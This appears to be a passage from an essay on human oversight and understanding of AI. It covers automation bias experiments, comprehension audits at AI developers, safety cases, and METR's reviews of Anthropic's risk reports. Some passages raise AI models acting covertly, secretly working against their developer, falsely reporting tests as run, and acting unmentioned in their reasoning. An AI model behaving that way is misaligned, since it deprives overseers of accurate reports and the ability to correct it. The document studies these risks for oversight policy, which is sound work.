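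On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. It follows that an overseer who doesn't meet all three is not responsible, and a bank that blames her anyway is using her as a moral crumple zone.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An obvious way to improve epistemic access is to show overseers how the system reached its output. In early experiments, this helped people notice mistakes less than many researchers had expected.

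In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how the model calculated its estimate and others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at following the model when it was useful, and seeing its workings made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the participants had too much information to take in. The result shows that two of the abilities on Speith and colleagues' list, predicting a system and assessing it, don't always improve together.

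In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

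Those participants were not experts, and professionals might have done better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. With a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Other clinicians also saw heat maps of what the biased model had relied on, which sometimes highlighted medically irrelevant parts of the image. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

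Training in AI may not be enough either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The half who received correct advice scored about 85%. The other half, who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, scored about 73%. The study was small, but these doctors had more training in AI than most overseers are likely to get.

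Some explanations do help people avoid relying on an AI's wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. They made little difference when checking was no easier than solving the maze. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

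These results are compatible if overseers use explanations in two ways. They may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable, in which case almost any explanation will reassure them. Or they may use it to check the system's answer against other information. "Income was the most important factor" gives the bank's overseer nothing to check. If her screen instead shows "income read as 3,800 euros" next to the payslip, she can quickly see the mistake without knowing anything else about how the network works.

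People's motivation may matter as much as what they see. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review an AI's suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. When people had to correct each error they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bank should expect its reviewers to accept more wrong decisions too if overriding the network is more work than agreeing with it.

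### When an overseer makes things worse

An overseer can catch most of a system's errors and still do more harm than good. Suppose the bank's network decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. The overseer spots and reverses 40 of the 50, but she also reverses one in ten of the 950 correct decisions, which introduces 95 new errors. The bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions instead of 50: the 10 she missed and the 95 she introduced.

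In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *h* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. She reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

or, rearranged, if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With the network wrong in 5% of cases, she must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. In the example she was only eight times as likely. If the engineers reduce the network's error rate to 1%, the required ratio rises to 99. An overseer who was good enough for the old network may therefore be a liability with the new one, although she is as skilled as before.

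This helps to explain a 2024 finding by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues report that the combination tended to lose accuracy where the AI was better than the people and to gain accuracy where it wasn't.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. A hospital may accept twenty unnecessary second scans to find one missed tumour. It can then give a missed tumour more weight in the formula, which will make a less discriminating overseer worth having. But someone has to choose the weight, and an instruction to "oversee the system effectively" doesn't specify it.

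### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Yet an agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide on its own can adopt it once a human is assigned to check the results, then blame that human when the algorithm harms someone. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green says that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

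The experiments support his premise about people's abilities, but it doesn't hold in every setting. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in the United States whose staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each call. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were still less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right. Unlike many participants in online experiments, they had other information about the families and were authorized to act on it.

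Whether people can oversee a system varies from one workplace to another, but organisations can find out by testing, and Green would largely agree. He proposes that an agency should have to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. His proposal differs from Article 14 in what happens while that evidence is missing. Article 14 lets a provider promise effective oversight first, and a court may ask for proof only after something has gone wrong. For systems that can do serious damage, it seems better to require the evidence first, as Green proposes.

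Testing doesn't answer all of his objection, though. Suppose the bank's overseers pass every test and correct every misread salary. If counting a house move against applicants is unfair, the bank will still treat them unfairly, and it can cite its overseers' test results in its defence. Tests of error detection measure whether people can make a system do what its owner wants, and someone else has to judge whether the owner's aim is right.

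### A checklist or a test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an inspector could check for effective oversight. With a checklist, the inspector would confirm that the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. With an empirical test, the inspector would have overseers monitor the system for a while and record whether they notice its errors and correct them properly.

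A checklist takes little effort and can immediately reveal some failures, such as a missing stop button, without an experiment. But the doctors in Pakistan would have passed the items on training. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option.

At the bank, the inspector could run an empirical test with 400 old applications for which she has established the right decision, making sure that the network's answer is wrong in 20 of them. An overseer reviews them in her usual working conditions. Suppose the overseer corrects 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly reverses 8 of the other 380 decisions. She has caught 80% of the errors with a false alarm rate of about 2%, a ratio of 38 to 1, which is good enough for a network that is wrong 5% of the time.

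Because the test contained only 20 errors, the overseer's true detection rate could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. The inspector can get a more precise estimate by testing ten overseers and combining the results, but she would then learn more about the bank's arrangements than about any one overseer.

She must also be careful about how many errors she plants. In a visual search experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People search less carefully when they rarely find anything, so a test full of errors would make overseers seem better at catching them than they are in their normal work. Airports deal with this by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray images that security staff check during an ordinary day. AESIA's guide likewise lists a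 "forced error" among its measures for human oversight. The bank could add a few files with known errors to each week's work, provided it made sure that none of the planted decisions reached a real applicant.

Such tests take time and expertise, and Langer and colleagues warn that they may demand too many resources. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, though the arithmetic above suggests that a bank should do so at least whenever it retrains the network, since a change in the error rate changes how good the overseers have to be. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. A regulator could go further and require an experiment wherever someone could lose her home or health because of a wrong decision. Providers could run one large study for many customers, and each deployer could then check on a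 smaller scale that its own staff perform about as well.

Some problems don't show up in individual files. An overseer who reads one refused application at a time can't tell that the network refuses part-time workers far more often than similar full-time workers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review combined results, for example over days or weeks, and may have the system redesigned. They add a third layer for legal compliance, and judge all three by whether they make harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a bank with one analyst who compares refusal rates every week may have better oversight than one with fifty clerks who approve refusals all day.

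A test of whether overseers can detect unfairness also needs an agreed right answer, which the inspector may not have. She can establish what an applicant earned, but people disagree about what counts as fair, and some definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. She can still test whether overseers detect a particular pattern, such as a higher refusal rate for part-time workers, if the rule requires them to look for it.

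### "Properly understand"

The phrase "properly understand" in clause (a) is too vague to enforce by itself. A provider could claim that an overseer understands the network if she knows the accuracy figures in the instructions, while a critic could insist that she must know what its weights do. But the clause covers only the "relevant" capacities and limitations, and it links understanding to detecting and addressing anomalies. An overseer therefore doesn't need to know what the weights do, since she can spot a misread salary without that knowledge. It is also doubtful that knowing the accuracy figures is enough, because someone could recite them and still miss every anomaly.

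Given this purpose, the accounts of understanding set different standards. If understanding is knowledge of the relevant facts, a short quiz on the instructions would test it. Nearly everyone could pass, but the experiments give little reason to think that those who pass will catch errors. If understanding consists of abilities, the overseer must be able to predict where the network will go wrong, recognise its errors, and say what would have changed a decision. This standard is definite once the regulator sets pass marks for how many errors she catches and how many correct decisions she reverses. Trained staff can probably meet it for a system with one narrow task, and it serves the purpose better than the quiz because it measures much of what the law requires of them.

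The overseer can work with a simplified understanding of the network. She might use a list of warning signs, such as scanned payslips, seasonal work and foreign currencies, and ignore everything else about the network. The list is true enough for her job as long as most errors carry one of the signs, and somebody has to check that they do. She can also rely on the provider's tests for how often the network fails with each kind of applicant. This deference is warranted if the tests were sound and covered applicants like the bank's. But she can't defer to the provider about whether the payslip in front of her shows 38,000 or 3,800.

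Clause (a) can't sensibly require overseers to know all of a system's limitations, because no one can understand a limitation that hasn't been discovered. The provider has to disclose the known and foreseeable ones. For the rest, the clause mentions "unexpected performance", which an overseer can prepare for only by learning what normal results look like and having time to investigate anything odd. An inspector could test this by planting a few errors of a kind that the instructions don't mention.

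A clearer rule would require overseers to detect a stated share of a system's serious errors under normal working conditions, without wrongly reversing more than a stated share of its correct decisions. It would still need separate provisions for authority, working hours and incentives, because an overseer who passes the test can later be too tired or too afraid of her manager to use what she knows. If well-trained people with enough time repeatedly fail the test, more training is unlikely to help. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and a provider should not be able to sell a system for a use in which competent people cannot do so.

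## Requiring developers to understand frontier AI

A bank that can't work out why its network fails can ask the company that built it, but if that company doesn't know either, there is nobody left to ask. Some safety plans would therefore require the developers of frontier AI to understand what they have built before they release it or use it to build something stronger. Complying may be hard even for these companies, which employ many of the leading experts on AI, because AI now does much of their work and their staff approve code and experiments that they have had little time to read.

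### More code than anyone can read

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collect AI companies' disclosures about how much of their work AI does. Google said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve. OpenAI reported 80%, and Anthropic said that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its products and research. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. A person can do all of that without understanding the result. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

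An expert could understand most of this code if she had the time. AI may one day produce work that people can't follow however long they study it, but Bodkin and colleagues think the volume alone could overwhelm human oversight long before then.

They looked for signs of this in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. A colleague who can read 200 lines an hour carefully enough to notice mistakes would have needed about 31 hours a quarter to check one contributor's work at the start of that period, and about 89 by the end.

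Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, as they had in 2024, but their comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of the earlier rate. For changes with traces of AI, the rate fell to 36%. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from the few accounts that submit hundreds a quarter. These groups overlap, so the figures can't be combined exactly, but commenting about 40% as often per line on nearly three times as much code produces roughly as many comments as before. That is what one would expect if reviewers had three times the work and the same hours as in 2024.

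Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because the code may have improved, or reviewers may now ask an AI model instead of the contributor. Public projects also differ from the private work of the leading companies. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, none of those companies reports any measure of whether its staff understand what AI agents produce.

### Finishing a task without learning from it

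Reading code takes skill as well as time, and engineers may not acquire that skill if AI does the work they used to learn from. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of a program run. Half could use an AI assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

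The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. All of them finished both tasks, however, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them how. Finding errors is also the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most.

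Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those who had the assistant by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
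| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the table shows that finished work can be a poor guide to understanding. The two people who scored 86% and the four who scored 39% all submitted code that the assistant had written, and a manager who saw only the code couldn't have told them apart.

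Other experiments have found that AI can improve people's immediate performance while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how the tool is designed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews these experiments but does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Many developers feel that they are learning more. Of 331 Microsoft developers surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 37% described using AI for work they previously couldn't do, and some said they had learned new skills from it. They may be right, but people overestimate how well they understand even zips and locks, so a company that wants to know what its engineers understand shouldn't rely on asking them.

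### The Understanding Basis

Companies in dangerous industries have long had to write safety cases. A good one used to be evidence that somebody at the company understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. A language model can now produce a fluent safety case that nobody has thought through. Robin Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance*, warns that such documents are losing their connection to the understanding they are meant to express. He borrows the term "epistemic debt" for what builds up when software becomes more capable faster than people's understanding of it grows.

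Bloomfield proposes two further documents, both based on Elgin's theory of understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) develop them in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* and apply them to an invented company, RobotCorp. It makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The agent could write code that injures someone years later, either by mistake or because it is secretly working against the company.

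The first document, an *Understanding Basis*, argues that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It takes the safety case and adds answers to four questions:

- *Does the argument hold together?* Its steps must follow from one another and survive people's attempts to refute them.
- *Is it tied to evidence?* Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the model that RobotCorp wanted to use, but reviewers found that its tests only weakly supported its stronger claims.
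- *Are its simplifications true enough for this decision?* DeepMind's case compares the model's ability to act unnoticed with a human's, which could understate the danger if a model can hide its actions in ways no human would think of.
- *Does it fit what people know from elsewhere?* When the team compared RobotCorp's case with British guidance on disloyal employees, they noticed that it ignored the possibility that the AI might influence RobotCorp's staff.

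Barrett and colleagues also tell reviewers to be suspicious of a case that fits together too well, because its writers may have left out awkward facts. This warning is useful for reviewing text from language models, which tends to read smoothly whether or not it is right.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

The person making the decision could leave an Understanding Basis unread, so she writes a *Personal Understanding Statement* claiming that she understands enough to make the decision. She has to understand four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and why the company is facing this decision and not another. On the last point, for example, RobotCorp wants to develop software faster, and it could train its engineers instead of buying an AI agent.

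For each of these she shows that she can do five things. The team devised tests for them, including these:

| Ability | A test for RobotCorp's decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, reconstruct how bad code could end up harming someone |
| Explain | Describe the system and its risks on one page for a production-line operator |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if the company had half as many people checking the code |
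| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in an analysis |
| Revise | Say what evidence would change the recommendation |

This is close to what Hills and Speith et al. ask for, but the statement also records where she depends on other people. She marks each part of the case as *direct grasp*, if she can reconstruct and defend it herself, or as *warranted deference*. She also lists what she doesn't grasp and notes whether her decision depends on it.

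The main claim in RobotCorp's safety case included a probability target of 1 in 10,000. In one entry, the team member playing the decision-maker recorded that she grasped the derivation of this figure "not at all" and that her decision depended on it. The method then allows her to find out, to defer to somebody with good reason, or to decline to decide. She couldn't defer to anyone because, according to the team's list of weaknesses, nobody had derived the figure. A manager without such a list might well have signed, reassured by how precise the target looked.

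The same method lets her ignore other gaps. Another team member recorded that he knew only the role of the AI model's internal architecture, and that this didn't matter because people would check the agent's code and physical safeguards would limit the robots, however the model worked inside. He also only partly understood whether RobotCorp could find and recall faulty code that was already in its customers' robots. That didn't matter for the current decision, whether to keep investing in safeguards, but it would matter when the company decided whether to use the agent.

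The team never took the tests it devised. Four people each worked on one of the four things to be understood, so nobody showed that they understood all four, and the team had no evidence yet on how well the proposed safeguards would work. The trial did change their plans. They began by asking whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent and ended by asking only whether it should keep developing safeguards. This suggests that the method makes people think, but it doesn't show that a manager who completes the statement will understand more than one who doesn't. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what happens in a large company, where the chief executive may defer to a technical director, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Even if each of them has good reason to trust the next person down, the chief executive may not know how much information was lost as it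 passed up the chain.

### Comprehension audits

A frontier AI company makes thousands of smaller choices before anyone decides whether to release a model. Bodkin and colleagues would have outside auditors sample this work and examine the people responsible for it. Each sample would be a "contribution", such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Even if hundreds of AI agents worked on a contribution, the people who directed them and accepted the results would be responsible for all of it.

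The auditors study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The team may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must thoroughly know the design, the code's behaviour and the project's history, and be familiar with the results and how they were analysed. Nobody has to know everything, as long as at least one person can answer questions on each important point. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it and didn't just read up on it afterwards.

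In one of Bodkin and colleagues' invented cases, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a test stops early, the leader replies that the program leaves that version out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the others, so a version that never finished its tests could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every change to the program.

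A team can also pass outright, or on condition that it fills a smaller gap by a deadline. If a team fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a department fails repeatedly, the company suspends the department's right to release anything and withdraws what it has already released. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues don't want the company to punish individuals, partly so that staff don't become moral crumple zones for work they had no time to understand.

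Poor judgement isn't a reason to fail a team. In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test, and wrongly assumes that a normal second result settles the matter. She passes because she can explain what she did, which causes she considered and what she still doesn't know.

### How many audits a company needs

The calculation is the same as for a run of trials without a failure. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, *n* randomly chosen audits all find nothing with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For the auditors to have a chance *p* of finding at least one failure, this must equal 1 − *p*, so

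*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, they need *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 ≈ 16.01 audits, rounded up to 17. If only one contribution in ten would fail, they need 44 audits, and for one in twenty they need 90.

The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a team that doesn't understand its work. If auditors are fooled one time in five, a quarter of contributions would still be bad but only a fifth would fail, and the auditors would need 21 audits instead of 17. Even 17 passes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 16%, so a company with a perfect record might still have no one who understands about one in six of its contributions. An audit programme of this size can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but to find a few badly understood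 parts of a system, auditors have to use warning signs to choose what to audit.

### Why a model behaves as it does

The audits don't require teams to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or to understand deep learning better than the industry generally does. Suppose a new model sometimes reports that it has run a test when it hasn't. The team could explain its training data, its code and the evaluation that caught the problem, and pass the audit even if nobody knew why the model does this. People outside the company might well think the cause was the main thing to find out.

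Bodkin and colleagues defend the exemption by arguing that nobody could pass without it. That is fair, since interpretability researchers can so far explain only particular mechanisms in large models. A rule that demanded more would amount to a ban on developing such models, and a legislator who wants a ban should propose one openly. Much can also go wrong in ordinary code, such as the program that ranked unfinished tests, and people can understand that code if they make the effort.

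The exemption is still too generous in one respect, because it ties the standard to what the industry knows. If companies all stopped investigating why their models misbehave, they would all still pass. A regulator could instead keep its own list of questions that researchers have shown to be answerable, and extend it as their methods improve.

The Personal Understanding Statement is useful for release decisions, which need more than the audit. The person approving the model would have to write down that nobody knows why it reports running tests it never ran, and whether her decision depends on knowing why. It may not if customers will use the model to correct their spelling, but it clearly does if the company wants the model to run the safety tests on its successor. She can't defer to an expert in that case, because no expert knows why either.

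A rule that developers must understand frontier AI covers several demands, which should be judged separately. One is to explain all of a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do. A company can require its researchers to be able to explain the work they approve, and auditors can check whether they can. It can also require the person who approves a release to know the argument for the model's safety, including its gaps. This last demand comes closest to the rule's purpose, provided that person has the authority to refuse the release when a gap matters.

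### Written reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is much easier to understand than a model's weights, and some people propose that developers avoid design and training choices that would make it unreadable. An investigator could then read what a model wrote before it deleted a file.

A model's written reasoning can be readable without being complete. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that a model can act in ways its written reasoning doesn't mention. A bad plan in the text is important evidence, but an investigator who finds none can't conclude that the model had no such plan. She has to compare the text with what the model did and with other evidence.

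A rule that developers keep reasoning readable also resembles the UN experts' wording that a weapon's effects "can be understood", since it doesn't require anyone to have read the text. With thousands of agents, nobody could read it all, and companies mostly have other models read it. The rule is still worth having, because keeping reasoning readable takes little effort compared with recovering the same information from a model's weights. An auditor can also test compliance by giving people samples of reasoning and asking them what the model was about to do.

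### Outsiders who judge what a developer understands

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has begun to examine whether a developer's understanding supports its conclusions. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers hadn't intended. The company acknowledged, among other limitations, that the models might be better at acting covertly than it believed. It also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hard to weigh because the assessment is about Claude.

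Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published a review of that part of the report in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

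Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk without understanding its models well enough to be sure. That may be enough for the models of July 2026, but limited capability is a poor reason to feel safe about the next model, because the company is building it to be more capable. Anthropic would then need the understanding that the reviewers found lacking.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. The reviewers assessed a written argument, which is roughly what an Understanding Basis would contain. They did not examine whether the executives who relied on the argument could explain or defend it.

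METR has since gained much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access like that of employees, to "close the gap" between what evaluators and the company understand. The team first studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that this speedup posed little risk of catastrophe in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

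Members of the public can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust METR. They have some reason to, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. But even with METR's greater access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about what to make of it. Outsiders who learn what a company understands may therefore find that the company doesn't understand enough.

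### Cost, delay and rehearsed answers

Companies will object that audits take up the time of people they can't spare. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours of work, and the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is a small amount of work for a frontier AI company. Finding qualified auditors will be harder than funding them, because they have to know as much as the people they examine, and the companies would like to hire them too. Nobody has run such a trial yet. If one found no failures, it could mean the staff understood their work or the auditors asked poor questions. The auditors could check their questions by also examining a few volunteers about projects those volunteers had never worked on. The volunteers should fail if the questions are good.

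Delay is a more serious objection. A company that pauses a release may lose customers to an unaudited rival that may be more careless. Bodkin and colleagues answer that governments should eventually require audits of every such company, which would remove this disadvantage at least within one country. A pause also affects only releases that depend on the failed contribution, and it lasts only as long as the team needs to understand its own work. A one-day pause does the company little harm, and if the team needs three months, the company was about to release something that nobody there could have explained. Urgent security fixes should be exempt, though, because delaying one could do more harm than releasing code that its team only half understands.

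Staff might also rehearse their answers or get them from an AI model. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and record participants' screens to be sure that nobody cheated. Auditors should therefore meet staff in person.

Some evidence suggests that supervised tests of this kind work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a website where programmers practise for competitions and can use AI freely. Yao compared them with entrants to two international contests that are supervised in person and forbid AI. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit programmers who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Auditors who ask about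 open-ended research will find it harder to tell these two groups apart, because their questions lack the definite answers that contest problems have. But they can ask follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer doesn't cover, as the auditor did about the test that stopped early.

Cramming is less of a problem than cheating. A team that learns how its program works only in the week before an audit approved the program without understanding it, and the auditors should say so, but at least somebody now understands it. If the auditors choose projects at random and give little notice, a team can't know which ones to cram for, so it has good reason to understand each one before approving it.

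## Whether the demands survive superhuman systems

A team that fails a comprehension audit can usually fix the problem by studying its own work for longer. That may not be possible with a *superhuman system*, one that outperforms the best human experts at the task they are overseeing. The overseers couldn't have found its answers themselves, and they might not understand some of them however long they study.

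### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Nobody can yet explain most of what a large language model does. The cause could be *opacity*, a lack of tools or access, or *incomprehensibility*, where no human mind could follow the model even with full access and good tools. A government can reduce opacity by funding better tools, but not incomprehensibility. An expert who is stuck can't easily tell which of the two is the cause.

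*Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an expert who was stuck for a few weeks on a proof found by AI. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. That night she texted him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its central construction was "some alien craziness". She then spent nearly all her time on the proof, working with several colleagues and an AI model. By the end of the month she was giving other theorists talks on her "mental map" of it.

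An explanation's length seems to be better evidence that people can't understand it than an expert's first reaction. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, with no ordinary paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages. Someone who read ten pages every working day would need about 24 years to finish it. But there may be a much shorter proof, and Alpöge himself bets that most of this one is unnecessary.

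To show that something is incomprehensible, one would have to rule out every short explanation of it. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any consistent formal system of the usual kind, there is a length L such that the system can't prove that any particular string of symbols needs a program longer than L to print it, even though all but finitely many strings do. So we can't generally expect a proof that a network's behaviour has no short description. Researchers can sometimes prove that no explanation of one fixed kind will work, for example that no decision tree with fewer than 50 questions matches a given network, but this doesn't rule out a better kind of explanation that somebody may invent later.

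What people can follow also depends on the concepts they already have. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) describes a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the kind we use to add hours on a clock. It learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which turn addition into rotation around a circle. The researchers could decode this method only because they could recognise Fourier structure when they saw it, which is roughly what Strevens means by grasp. People without that mathematics might have found the network incomprehensible.

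Psychologists have measured how many interacting factors people can consider at once. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people with experience of interpreting data to read charts in which several factors interacted. Their accuracy dropped when the number of factors rose from three to four, and was no better than chance with five. A network in which the effect of a missed payment depends on income, address, age and working hours all at once would exceed that limit. People can partly get around it by writing things down or finding one concept that covers several factors, so it limits what they can hold in mind rather than what they can eventually understand.

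The best available evidence that humans can't understand a system would be a learning curve that flattens. Suppose good experts have full access to the system and the best tools for ten years, and researchers regularly test them on what it would do in altered cases. If their scores stop rising well below what the job requires, and new tools don't raise them, it becomes reasonable to conclude that the system is incomprehensible, though a later discovery could still overturn that conclusion.

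Legislators seldom need to know whether people will ever understand a system before they write a rule about it. An overseer who must approve a decision this afternoon faces the same problem whether that understanding comes in 2040 or never. The distinction matters more for whether the rule should later change, so a rule about an opaque system should include a date for checking whether the tools for understanding it have improved.

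### Understanding proofs that AI found

Mathematics is a good place to see whether people can follow superhuman answers, because the answers are public and experts badly want to understand them.

One example concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose you are choosing guests from 100 people, subject to conditions such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, every method needs about 2 to the power *cn* steps for the hardest cases with *n* people, where *c* is a fixed number above zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis by finding algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

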